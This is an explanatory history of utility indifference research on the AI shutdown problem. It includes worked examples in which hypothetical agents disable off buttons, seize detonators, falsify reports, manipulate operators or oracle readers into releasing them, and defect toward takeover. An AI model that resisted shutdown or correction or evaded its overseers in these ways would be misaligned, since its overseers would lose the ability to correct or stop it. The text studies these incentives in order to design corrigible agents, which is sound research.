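# The history of utility indifference research, 2010 to 2026

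## Why a goal-directed agent would resist being switched off

Utility indifference is a family of methods for designing artificial agents that gain nothing by preventing or causing their own shutdown or correction. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, set out the first version in 2010. The methods change the agent's goal by adjusting the numbers it uses to rank possible futures, so that a future in which its operators switch it off ranks equally with one in which they leave it running. Indifference is one approach to the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful agent that shuts down on command and neither prevents nor causes the command. Shutdown is the simplest case of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist its makers' attempts to correct it.

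Two institutes recur in this history. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Armstrong worked, was a research group at Oxford that studied large-scale risks to humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation formerly called the Singularity Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written when it still had that name, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from machines that improve themselves and quickly outstrip human intelligence.

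In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. They argue that the difficulty begins when an agent is autonomous and generally intelligent enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or building further agents that have no button.

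### Terms from decision theory

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. For a chess-playing robot, the number might be how many games it goes on to win. The numbers need not correspond to any feeling. When the outcome is uncertain, the relevant quantity is expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

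A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. "Work until the operator presses the button, then stop" is a policy, and so is "cut the button's wire on the first morning, then work". An expected utility maximiser follows whichever available policy has the highest expected utility. Because only the comparison between policies matters, adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, does not change the agent's choices. Adding a constant to only some outcomes can change them, and indifference methods use this.

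In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk given in Memphis in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that an advanced AI system would behave like this. As he summarises the theorem, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, under some utility function and some probabilities, or it will be open to losing resources without any benefit by its own standards. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off. Omohundro expected competitors to exploit such flaws, and he expected a system able to rewrite itself to remove them before anyone did.

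Throughout this history, proposals for indifference have also differed in the kind of expectation they use. One kind is the conditional expectation, the average over the cases in which an event in fact happens. Suppose that it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, and that each rainy day brings 6 millimetres. Commuters read the forecast and carry umbrellas on 25 of the rainy days and 5 of the dry ones. The average rainfall over those 30 umbrella days, written E[rain | umbrellas], is 25 × 6 / 30 = 5 millimetres.

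If the mayor hands every commuter an umbrella on a random day, the expected rainfall is still 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 millimetres, because umbrellas do not cause rain. This figure is a causal counterfactual, the expected value if someone forced the event to happen from outside. It is written E[rain | do(umbrellas)], where "do" marks the intervention. A shutdown button is like the umbrellas. Operators tend to press it when they see something going wrong, so the cases in which they press it are worse on average than those in which a short circuit triggers it at a random moment.

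### The argument that self-preservation serves most goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One of these is self-protection. He illustrated it with a chess robot, which he chose because its goal looks harmless. The robot gets utility only from playing chess, and it can't play while it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off has very low utility for the robot. This argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death or that its utility function includes survival.

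*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) addressed roboticists' common reply to nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" It argued that if a chess robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, the robot has reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and its utility function attaches no negative weight to murder.

Suppose an agent gains 10 if it keeps running and 0 if its operators switch it off. The operators will press the off button with probability 0.3, but the agent can disable the button beforehand, which reduces its gain by 1. Its expected gain is 7 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so an agent that maximizes expected gain will disable the button.

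- Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.
- Disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

So the agent disables the button, and would do so for any loss of utility below 3, because it expects to lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 by leaving the button in place. In general, the agent does better by disabling the button whenever p × G > c, where p is the probability of a press, G is the utility the agent gains by continuing, and c is the utility it loses by disabling the button. A low probability of shutdown therefore gives little protection when the agent has much to gain by continuing. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a press and a gain of 10,000, the agent would still give up as much as 10 to disable the button. Adding the same amount to both utilities does not help either. If running is worth 110 and shutdown 100, leaving the button in place has an expected utility of 107 and disabling it 109,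 so the agent makes the same choice.

This calculation doesn't include the operators' reasons for pressing the button. They may have realised that they gave the agent the wrong goal, and the agent may know this. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different one, U*. By default, the agent still has an incentive to stop them from changing its utility function to U*, because a future spent maximising U* scores poorly under U.

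Eliezer Yudkowsky, of MIRI, had made the underlying point about goals in a draft (Yudkowsky 2006) of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He argued that the ability to change one's motives does not supply a motive to change them. This was a reply to people who thought a safe AI impossible because a powerful enough system could rewrite its own code and so break any constraint. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. This stability is reassuring if the programmers got the AI's goal right. If they got it wrong, the AI would have the same reason to keep the wrong goal, and the chapter warns that an AI more intelligent than its programmers might actively resist correction and would probably win.

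Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at FHI, gave the argument its most careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one such aim. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent has a reason to survive because it can later act to make that goal more likely to come about. Bostrom concluded only that agents that place no value on their own survival would still care about it "instrumentally to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions.

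He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He pointed out that hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, though filing taxes serves many human goals.

Two of Bostrom's refinements bear directly on shutdown. The first is that software can copy itself or move to another machine, so the survival of a particular computer may matter much less to an advanced program than the survival of its goal. An operator who switches off one machine may therefore meet no resistance but fail to stop the program. The second is that even an agent with a small, finite task may have a reason to stay on. Bostrom imagined an expected utility maximiser whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep inspecting them to make sure that they meet the specification, and each check slightly raises the probability of success. It therefore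 never has a reason to stop unless some alternative has higher expected utility.

Omohundro noted an exception for goals such as "turning yourself off", which he called perverse and irrelevant to most real systems. Researchers on indifference later made a goal of this kind central to their work, as the one an agent should pursue once its operators have pressed the button. Omohundro and Bostrom also listed circumstances in which an agent would let its goals change. For instance, it might want others to trust its promises, or find that storing part of its utility function uses too many resources. Bostrom added a stranger case that depends on the umbrella distinction. An agent that ranks its actions by conditional expectation treats its own choices as evidence, so it might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be a sign that similar agents elsewhere had adopted one too.

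The calculation of 7 against 9 assumes no human emotion and no evolutionary past, so it withstands two objections that Omohundro (2016) recalled hearing from audiences in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. Some people told him that he was anthropomorphising, and others that his reasoning held only for creatures that had evolved. The objection that economics does not describe intelligence is stronger. The conclusion follows easily if a system maximises expected utility over future outcomes, knows that it can be switched off, and has an easy way to prevent this, but Omohundro and Bostrom differ on whether real systems will come to fit that description. Omohundro held that self-improving systems would remove their inconsistencies. Bostrom saw no strong general reason for them to do so, because an agent that expects no bookmaker to exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them.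 The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised the argument at more length. It is safest to read the argument as a claim about what follows by default from a certain kind of design, which the work on indifference took as its starting point.

### Why penalties looked inadequate

The obvious remedy, penalizing resistance, does not remove the agent's incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose the designers subtract 3 from the agent's utility whenever it disables the button. Disabling is now worth 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 and leaving the button alone is still worth 7, so the agent leaves it alone. But the agent still loses 10 if it is shut down, and it still does better by any route that avoids shutdown, reduces its utility by less than 3 and falls outside the wording of the penalty. If falsifying its reports reduces its utility by 2 and leaves the operators with no reason to press the button, that route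 is worth 8. The designers can add a penalty for falsified reports, but the agent then has reason to look for a third route.

Soares and colleagues objected to penalizing an agent for deceiving or manipulating its programmers, or for blocking access to the shutdown button. They argued that a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to search for "exotic ways" of influencing the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception it was given. Omohundro made an early version of this argument in a 2008 talk, about attempts to stop a system from modifying itself. He suggested that if programmers gave a system a revulsion against touching its own source code, it might build proxy agents to run the altered computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make the changes there. Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the theme in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*,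 part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they present finding a clever technical solution and finding a way past a guardrail as the same kind of thinking.

A penalty on anything that makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, rather than on particular methods, would also discourage desirable behavior. Soares and colleagues observe that an agent might take extra care to ensure that a new subagent obeys shutdown commands, and that this might reassure the programmers and make them less inclined to press the button.

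A large enough penalty that covered every way of resisting shutdown would work, but the objection is that nobody should expect to write one for an agent cleverer than its designers. Soares and colleagues also objected to perfectly worded penalties, because the agent would still search for ways to defeat its operators. They thought it a mistake to build such a search even in the belief that it would fail, and compared it to fixing a toaster designed in a way that burns the bread by adding a cooling unit to fight the heater. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to resist.

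## 2010: Armstrong's first report

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed changing an agent's utility function so that the agent gains nothing by tampering with one particular device that can destroy it. The change adjusts the utility of the futures in which the device destroys the agent, so that on average they are worth as much as the futures in which the device fails. Unlike a penalty, this does not require the designers to foresee how the agent might avoid shutdown. FHI issued the five-page paper as its Technical Report 2010-1. Armstrong also posted an earlier version online, where readers argued with him about it.

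### The person with the detonator

Armstrong imagined an AI whose makers do not fully know its motivations. They would like it to cooperate with humanity. Failing that, they want to destroy it before it can "defect", his word for turning against them. So someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the slightest hint of defection. But the AI could first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, and Armstrong thought this would add only slight difficulty for an AI much more intelligent than people.

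Now suppose the AI is indifferent to whether the explosives go off, and nothing else about it has changed. Taking control of the detonator adds steps that can go wrong and gains the AI nothing. If the AI decides to defect, it will most likely leave the detonator alone, because the simpler plan is more likely to succeed. The person in the room can then press the button.

The easiest way to make the AI indifferent would be to set the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of defecting successfully. Armstrong rejected this because someone would first have to know which futures count as defection and how much the AI values them. Anyone who knew that could set the utility of those futures to zero or minus infinity, and would not need the explosives. He wanted a method that would work even when the utility function is too complicated for its makers to understand, as long as they could read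 and change it.

His solution was to put a random event, which he called X, between the button press and the explosion. In the version he posted online, pressing the button triggers a quantum measurement, whose result is usually thought to be undetermined by the earlier state of the world. The explosives go off if the result is 1 but not if it is 0. The makers set p, the probability of a 1, very close to certainty.

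The method depends on a small chance that the explosives will fail. The AI's makers don't know what utility to assign to its destruction, so they copy the utility from the futures in which someone presses the button and the explosives fail. If the explosives were certain to go off, there would be no such futures.

### A worked example

Suppose the explosives go off with probability 0.99 when the person presses the button, and the person always presses it if the AI defects. The AI's original utility function, u, assigns 100 to a successful takeover, 60 to cooperating, and 0 to being destroyed or otherwise failing. Disarming the explosives and then defecting succeeds with probability 0.95, so that plan is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95. Defecting without disarming succeeds only if the explosives are duds, so it is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. The best plan under u is to disarm and then defect.

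Armstrong's adjusted utility function, v, gives futures in which the explosives destroy the AI a value of 100, the same as futures in which they fail. Under v, defecting without disarming the explosives is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100 = 100. The values of cooperating and of disarming the explosives stay the same, because nobody presses the button in those futures.

| Plan | Worth under u | Worth under v | Chance that the AI takes over |
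|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Disarm, then defect | 95 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Defect without disarming | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

Under v the AI defects without disarming the explosives, which almost certainly destroy it. The method reduces the chance of a takeover from 95 in 100 to 1 in 100, but it does not make the AI more cooperative, because the AI defects under both functions.

The method can turn a cooperative AI into one that defects. If the explosives were harder to disarm, so that the second plan was worth only 50, an AI that maximised u would cooperate, because the explosives would deter it. An AI that maximised v would not be deterred, so it would defect and probably be destroyed. Armstrong accepted this in an online discussion of the paper. He suggested adding a second batch of explosives, as separate from the first as possible, and leaving the AI caring about that one. The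 second batch would deter the AI from defecting, and its makers would still have the first, which the AI would have no reason to disarm.

### Sorting worlds by their history

The example has only one kind of dud, but a real AI would face a huge number of possible futures, and its makers would need to know which duds to copy from. Armstrong's first idea was to pool the futures, so that the average utility of those with X = 1 would equal the average utility of those with X = 0. Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could make the two averages unequal.

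Armstrong illustrated the problem with an AI that may or may not have a backup copy of itself. There are four equally likely futures, since the AI either has a backup or doesn't, and the explosives either fire or fail. The AI values every future at 2 except the one in which the explosives destroy it and it has no backup, which it values at 0. The average is 2 when the explosives fail and 1 when they fire, so pooling adds 1 to both futures in which they fire. Destruction is now worth 3 with a backup and 1 without. Both averages are now 2, so the AI is indifferent as long as it doesn't know whether it has a backup.

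If it then finds it has no backup, being blown up is worth 1 and a dud is worth 2, so it has a reason to sabotage the detonator. If it finds it has one, being blown up is worth 3 and a dud is still worth 2, so it has a reason to get itself blown up.

To prevent this, Armstrong made a separate adjustment for each possible history. In his paper, a world is a complete course of events, before and after X. He puts two worlds in the same class, written E, if X happens in both and they have the same history up to that point. Each class divides into E1, the worlds where X turns out to be 1, and E0, the worlds where it turns out to be 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the conditional expectations of u in these two parts, meaning its averages weighted by probability.

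The new utility function v then has three rules:

- If X never happens in a world, v = u.
- If X happens and the result is 0, v = u.
- If X happens and the result is 1, v = u − U(E1) + U(E0), where E is the class to which the world belongs.

The amount added in the last rule, U(E0) − U(E1), is the compensation term. For the AI without a backup it is 2 − 0 = 2, and for the AI with one it is 2 − 2 = 0. Destruction is then worth exactly as much as a dud in either case, and finding out about the backup makes no difference. In the detonator example the compensation term is 100 − 0 = 100.

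Every world in E1 gets the same compensation, so v does not change how those worlds rank against one another. If an AI survived the explosion, it would make the same choices as under u. The adjustment affects only the comparison between the two results of X, so it matters only for decisions the AI makes before X.

### Why the adjustment works

The proof for a single class takes one line. Every world in E1 has had U(E1) subtracted and U(E0) added, so the average of v over E1 is

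U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0).

The function v does not change the utilities of the worlds in E0, so their average is also U(E0). The expected utility of reaching a point where X is about to happen is therefore p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0), which does not depend on the probability p.

Armstrong also had to show that nothing the AI learns before X can break this equality. Worlds in the same class are identical until X happens, so any evidence that rules out one of them before X rules out the others too. The evidence can therefore remove only whole classes, and the two averages are still equal in every class that remains. He concluded that an AI that maximises v makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p. It would treat explosives that go off 99 times in 100 the same as explosives that go off once in 100.

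One reader of the online version thought the sorting was unnecessary, since the utility of being stopped could follow the utility of carrying on as new information came in. Armstrong replied that an agent whose utility function kept changing in response to predictable inputs could be exploited, like Omohundro's traveller who drives in circles. It would have a reason to rewrite itself to stop the changes, and it might also avoid certain information. The two partly misunderstood each other, because the reader had meant a single fixed function all along. Armstrong's v is also fixed and assigns one permanent number to each world, so the compensation has to depend on the whole history up to X.

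### Why X should be a quantum measurement

The definitions work for any chance event, and Armstrong gave a coin toss and the future value of the stock market as examples. For a real device he recommended something like a quantum measurement, because an AI might predict an ordinary coin toss before the coin lands. If a result of 1 became certain, the compensation term would still require the average utility of the worlds in which the coin comes up 0, and that average is undefined when those worlds have zero probability. The AI's behavior would then depend on how its programmers had handled the error, and Armstrong wanted to avoid this extra point of failure. He thought that a coin toss in a chaotic environment might also work.

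A quantum measurement also keeps p constant, regardless of earlier events or what the AI has learned. Armstrong used this to prove that the equality still holds when the AI groups several classes together. For example, if two histories are equally likely and a dud is worth 100 after one and 40 after the other, the adjusted average over both is 70 whether X is 1 or 0. If p were instead 0.9 after the better history and 0.5 after the worse one, the average would be about 79 when X is 1 and 50 when X is 0.

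This result has two practical uses. An AI that cannot yet tell two histories apart can work out one compensation term for both, and replace it with separate terms when it learns to distinguish them, without making its earlier calculations for the combined group wrong. The makers can also check that the adjustment is still in place. If they have a simplified version of the AI's utility function that people can understand, they can sort worlds as finely as they are able and see whether the two averages match. (In his algebra Armstrong twice printed p − 1 where he needed 1 − p, but the slip does not affect the result.)

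### Limits that Armstrong acknowledged

The main practical obstacle is dividing all possible worlds into the right classes. Armstrong thought that people were unlikely to be able to do this and that the AI would be much better at it. But he also thought it potentially dangerous to leave the job to the AI while it was improving both itself and its picture of the world. Because the rule was simple, he hoped programmers could attach it to the utility function in a form they could inspect.

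Armstrong was also concerned about an AI that redesigns itself and replaces its utility function. He called the operation that turns u into v a filter, written F. Applying the filter a second time changes nothing, because the two averages are already equal, so the compensation is zero. Any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to X. The makers would therefore want to check that this holds for every new utility function the AI adopts.

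Armstrong found it plausible that an AI with an indifferent utility function would replace it only with another indifferent one, unless it had a reason to do otherwise, such as another agent having sworn to blow up any AI with an indifferent utility function. He did not prove this claim, and he warned that it was not automatically true. The argument that an AI will protect its goals partly supports him, since v is the AI's goal and it would have the usual reasons to keep it. However, he also noted in his online version that indifferent AIs have weaknesses that other AIs lack, so they would be at a disadvantage in competition.

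An AI could also defeat the filter's purpose without changing the filter. Armstrong's example was an AI that raises the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens. If the AI in the worked example raised the utility of disarming and then defecting from 95 to 105, it would go back to disarming the explosives. Its new utility function would pass the makers' check, because the check covers only worlds where X happens. He concluded that anyone using the method on a self-improving AI would need to be very careful.

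### What readers objected to

Several readers thought that Armstrong had assumed away the hard part. One argued that if the makers can read the AI's utility function, they can check directly whether it favours the outcomes they want, and if they can't read it, they can't filter it. Armstrong answered that knowing what a function is doesn't mean knowing where it will lead. A programmer might have the complete code of u and still be unable to predict which future would score highest. This answers the first half of the objection better than the second. Another reader expected an AI's utility calculation to be spread across a huge number of inputs and internal calculations, rather than contained in a separable piece of code. Armstrong granted that something, perhaps a simple subroutine, would need enough of a grip on u to apply the filter. His paper does not explain how to get that grip on an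 AI whose makers never wrote down a utility function.

Others asked why an AI that did not mind being blown up wouldn't blow itself up, since that would be easier than most tasks. The adjustment sets the value of being blown up to that of a dud, so an AI that sets off its own explosives gets only what it would have had if it had pressed the button and nothing had happened. It has no reason to do this unless someone offers it a reward for pressing. But it also has no reason to be careful. One reader pointed out that the AI might start flying aircraft or running a nuclear plant even when it knew its makers were about to destroy it. Armstrong agreed that this would be a problem, though he thought it better than letting the AI take over.

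#### A change of beliefs with the same effect

One reader, trying to work out what the adjusted AI would do, noticed that changing its beliefs would have the same effect. The makers could leave u alone and change the AI's prior, the probabilities it starts with. They would give every world where X = 1 a probability of zero and scale up the probabilities of the worlds where X = 0 so that the total stayed the same. In the detonator example, the probability of an explosion after the button is pressed would fall from 0.99 to 0, and the probability of a dud would rise from 0.01 to 1. Defecting without disarming would then be worth 1 × 100 = 100, as it is under v. An AI that maximises v therefore behaves as if it were certain that the explosives will fail.

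Armstrong agreed that altering the AI's prior would produce the same behaviour, but he preferred to change its utility function. An AI with the altered prior would hold a false belief. It might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. It would still rank a dud above an explosion, so it might act to change its prior back. If X came out as 1 and the AI survived, it would have seen something happen that it had thought impossible. Under v, the AI knows that the explosives will almost certainly destroy it, but it gains nothing by preventing this. Armstrong later developed the distinction into a formal method called effective disbelief.

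The same reader doubted that this would help much. Besides using the explosives, the person watching the AI might call someone at the power plant or press another button that the AI did not know about. An AI that ignored the explosives would therefore still have a reason to avoid alarming that person. The reader expected it to seem entirely cooperative until it was strong enough to beat every other countermeasure, and by then its indifference to the explosives would make little difference.

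Armstrong largely conceded the point. He thought there might be some difference, because the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first and so give its makers time to act. He admitted the explosives were not an ideal example and mentioned other uses, such as an AI that only answers questions and is indifferent to whether a random process erases its answers. The objection is serious for the original scenario. In the worked example, defecting without disarming is worth 100 only because the explosives are the sole obstacle. If the makers had another way to stop the AI that worked 90 times in 100, defecting without disarming would be worth 10 under v, and the AI would prefer to cooperate for 60 while it looked for a way around the second countermeasure.

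#### The lottery

Another reader argued that an indifferent agent could gain from a fair bet by arranging to die if it lost. Suppose the agent can buy a lottery ticket with a 99% chance of losing, which is worth −1, and a 1% chance of winning, which is worth 99. The ticket's expected utility is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by buying it. But if the agent also arranges to die if it loses, it survives only when it wins, and its utility is then 99. If the method sets the utility of dying equal to the average utility of surviving, dying is also worth 99. The whole plan is then worth 99, so the agent should buy the ticket.

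The first reply was that an agent that has already lost gains nothing by dying, since dying then has the same utility as losing and surviving. The reader answered with a version in which the agent commits itself in advance. It builds a helper that plays a lottery at 11 p.m., tries to kill the agent if the ticket loses, and otherwise pays the winnings into the agent's bank account at 1 a.m. The agent stops observing the world until midnight, so until then it cannot tell whether the ticket won. At midnight it learns whether anyone has tried to kill it, and if so, it dies. The reader took X to be what the agent learns at midnight and grouped all the evenings on which it runs this scheme into one class. In that class, the evenings without an attempt on the agent's life are mostly ones on which it has won, so dying takes on the value of winning.

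Armstrong replied that his method compares only worlds with the same history up to X. A winning evening and a losing evening have different histories, whether or not the agent was looking. He also pointed out that X in his paper is a quantum measurement inside the detonator. The helper can trigger the detonator after a losing ticket, but it cannot control the measurement's result. So the agent has already lost the lottery when X happens, and the method compares being blown up with surviving a dud. Both are worth −1. On a winning evening nobody triggers the detonator, and the agent gets 99. The plan is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, the same as buying the ticket without the helper.

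The reader accepted this and apologised for missing the part of the argument outside the formulas, but added that some of the confusion came from a definition based on what the AI could observe. Armstrong's online version did group together worlds that the AI could not tell apart by any observation available to it before X, whereas the paper groups worlds by their actual history.

Most of the protection, though, comes from the agent's inability to influence the measurement. Armstrong thought that, short of manipulating the probabilities of quantum events, the only way to break the indifference was to offer the AI a reward for giving it up. The lottery problem came up again in 2014, when researchers applied indifference to a shutdown button that the agent could cause people to press.

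## 2011 to 2015: From destroying an agent to changing its goals

Between 2011 and 2015, Armstrong applied the algebra from his 2010 report first to a question-answering AI's answers and then to cases where an agent's makers change its goals but keep it running.

### Oracles and their answers

An Oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling one, including utility indifference. In a companion paper, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong classed indifference as an "exotic" method, to be added to basic measures such as physical confinement. He mentioned the explosives again, but thought it more interesting to make an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people.

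An oracle might choose an answer for its effect on the reader, and in the extreme case persuade someone to let it out. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described a remedy in which the oracle's makers pass each answer through a random process that has a tiny chance of erasing it. They then assign the same utility to futures in which people read the answer as to futures in which the process erased it.

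Suppose an oracle gains 1 for an accurate answer, whether or not anyone reads it, and 5 if a misleading answer persuades a reader to connect the oracle to the internet. Answers are only occasionally erased before anyone reads them, so the misleading answer is worth almost 5, and the oracle gives it. The adjustment gives the cases where the answer is read the utility of the cases where it is erased. The misleading answer is then worth 0, because an erased answer persuades nobody, and the accurate one is still worth 1. If the makers instead gave the erased cases the utility of the read ones, the oracle would act as if people always read its answers, and the misleading answer would be worth 5.

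Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers the method much more briefly. The chapter on controlling an AI discusses "domesticity", giving an AI final goals that limit the scope of its ambitions. One example is an oracle that aims to answer correctly and otherwise to affect the world as little as possible. An endnote to that example cites Armstrong's 2010 report without describing it, and the book's index has no entry for indifference. Bostrom warned that an AI would make bad trade-offs if its measure of impact differed from ours. Indifference needs no such measure, since the makers have to define only the random event.

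Another endnote in the book is closer to the problem that Armstrong took up next. It concerns a "genie", an AI that carries out a command and then waits for another. Bostrom observed that even a genie that could not disobey a new command could act to prevent anyone from issuing one.

### Why an agent would steer what it learns

Armstrong's 2015 paper, from a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, that January, dealt with agents that learn their values from their programmers, other people or their surroundings, instead of starting with a complete set. Such an agent already has some values while it is learning others. If it can predict how people will answer its questions, it can use its present values to decide what to ask, or whether to ask at all. Armstrong called this motivated value selection. An agent might question someone who is tired, word its question ambiguously on purpose,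 or bribe the person answering. It might even take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself.

His toy case is called "Cake or Death", after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which function is correct, and it will adopt whichever one they name.

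Suppose the agent judges everything by its present, evenly split values. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one, worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and half the time it will hear "death" and cause three, worth 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. The mistake is using the agent's old values to judge what it will do after learning. Armstrong thought this mistake was easy to make without noticing.

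To correct it, he had the agent choose the action *a* that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) × P(u is correct | w)

Here *e* is the evidence so far, and P(w | e, a) is the probability of ending up in world *w* after action *a*. The inner sum is the average utility of that world over the possible utility functions *u*, each weighted by the probability in that world that *u* is correct. In a world where the programmers have said "cake", only cakes count. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

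This is not enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 rather than 1.5, and it would give up almost 1.5 to be told "cake".

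Armstrong's remedy borrows a rule from probability theory. Someone who updates beliefs correctly cannot expect new evidence to push a belief in a particular direction, because anyone who expected that should have changed the belief already. He required the same of values:

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct), for every *u* and every action *a*

He called this the conservation of expected ethics. An agent that knows its programmers will say "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking. An agent that doesn't know the answer can still learn it, moving from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the possible changes average to zero.

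Facts and values can combine to defeat even this rule. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. Without further guidance it makes three of whichever is easy, worth 1.5. Now a reliable source offers to say "the right one is the hard one". If the agent listens, it will make one of the right thing, worth 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet the rule is satisfied, because cake and death each remain correct with probability 0.5. Armstrong therefore extended the condition to hold given any fact *h*:

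E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

An agent that meets the extended condition and knows what the source would say already believes that if death is easy, then death is wrong, so it makes one unit of whichever option is hard, whether or not it listens.

With the corrected sum and the extended condition, the agent never avoids learning something it can learn without giving anything up, and it seeks information about its values only to make better decisions. Armstrong believed the extended condition was new, but he did not know how to build an agent that met it, and he suspected that requiring it for every possible fact might be too strict to be useful. He also saw a reason to depart from the condition, since a young agent should perhaps be eager to learn its values. But an eager agent might avoid a person whose contrary opinion would make it unlearn something.

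### Compensating an agent when its goal changes

Since he could not say how to build that agent, Armstrong turned to one he could specify. It starts with a utility function u, and its makers can send a signal telling it to adopt another, v. As with the detonator, the signal passes through a random process that nearly always lets it through but very occasionally blocks it for good. He wrote u→v for the case in which the signal gets through and u→u for the case in which the process blocks it. Before the signal, the agent maximises U = u + C, where C is a constant left over from any earlier changes. When the signal arrives, U becomes

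U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

The formula subtracts what the agent can expect to achieve under its new goal, v, and adds what it could have expected under its old goal if the change had failed. Both amounts are fixed at the moment of change, so afterwards the agent maximises v.

Suppose a workshop robot has a utility function u that counts chairs. It can build five chairs in the morning and five in the afternoon. At noon its makers may tell it to build tables, counted by v, or lamps, counted by z. It can build four tables or 20 lamps in an afternoon. C starts at 0.

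| At noon | U for the rest of the day | Expected output | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process blocks the signal | u | 10 chairs over the day | 10 |
| The robot switches to tables | v − 4 + 10 | 4 tables | 10 |
| The robot switches to lamps | z − 20 + 10 | 20 lamps | 10 |

If the robot judged the day by chairs alone, a switch to tables would leave it with 5. It would disable the receiver even if that took the time needed to build one chair, since it would still end up with 9. With the compensation, disabling the receiver is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 10. The robot also has no reason to provoke the signal or influence which new goal it gets. Each term in the formula is necessary. Without the 10, the robot would expect 0 after the change and would resist it. If the makers added the 10 but did not subtract the expected output, the robot would expect 14 from tables and 30 from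 lamps, so it would try to provoke the signal and get lamps as its new goal.

The goal can change more than once. After the switch to tables, C is 10 − 4 = 6. If the makers change their minds a minute later and ask for lamps, U becomes z − 20 + 4 + 6 = z − 10, and the robot again expects 10. However many times the goal changes, the expected value of U stays what it would have been under the first goal. The calculation works only if the expected values are finite, so Armstrong required the utilities to be bounded, or at least the utility the agent can produce.

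The 2010 formula is a special case of the 2015 one. If v is the same function as u, the 2015 formula subtracts the average of u when the signal gets through and adds its average when the signal fails, as the 2010 formula did for the explosion and the dud. But in 2010 an agent that survived the explosion would have carried on with its original goal, whereas the 2015 agent takes up a new one. The 2010 function was also fixed, while U changes with each signal. The agent is indifferent only to changes that arrive by the route its makers programmed, and Armstrong wanted it to keep resisting anyone who tampered with its values in some other way.

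### Acting as if the signal will fail

Soares and colleagues, who wrote their corrigibility paper with Armstrong, held that this version avoids the first failure of their own formula, managing the news, in which an agent arranges for its operators to press the button whenever things go badly. But they also held that it still leads the agent to act on what look like false beliefs.

The workshop example shows both points. Suppose a delivery of poor timber leaves the robot expecting to build only three chairs all day. If it then provokes the signal, its compensation is based on the three chairs it would have built had the process blocked that signal. It gains nothing, because the two cases in the formula differ only by chance, and the day was going equally badly in both.

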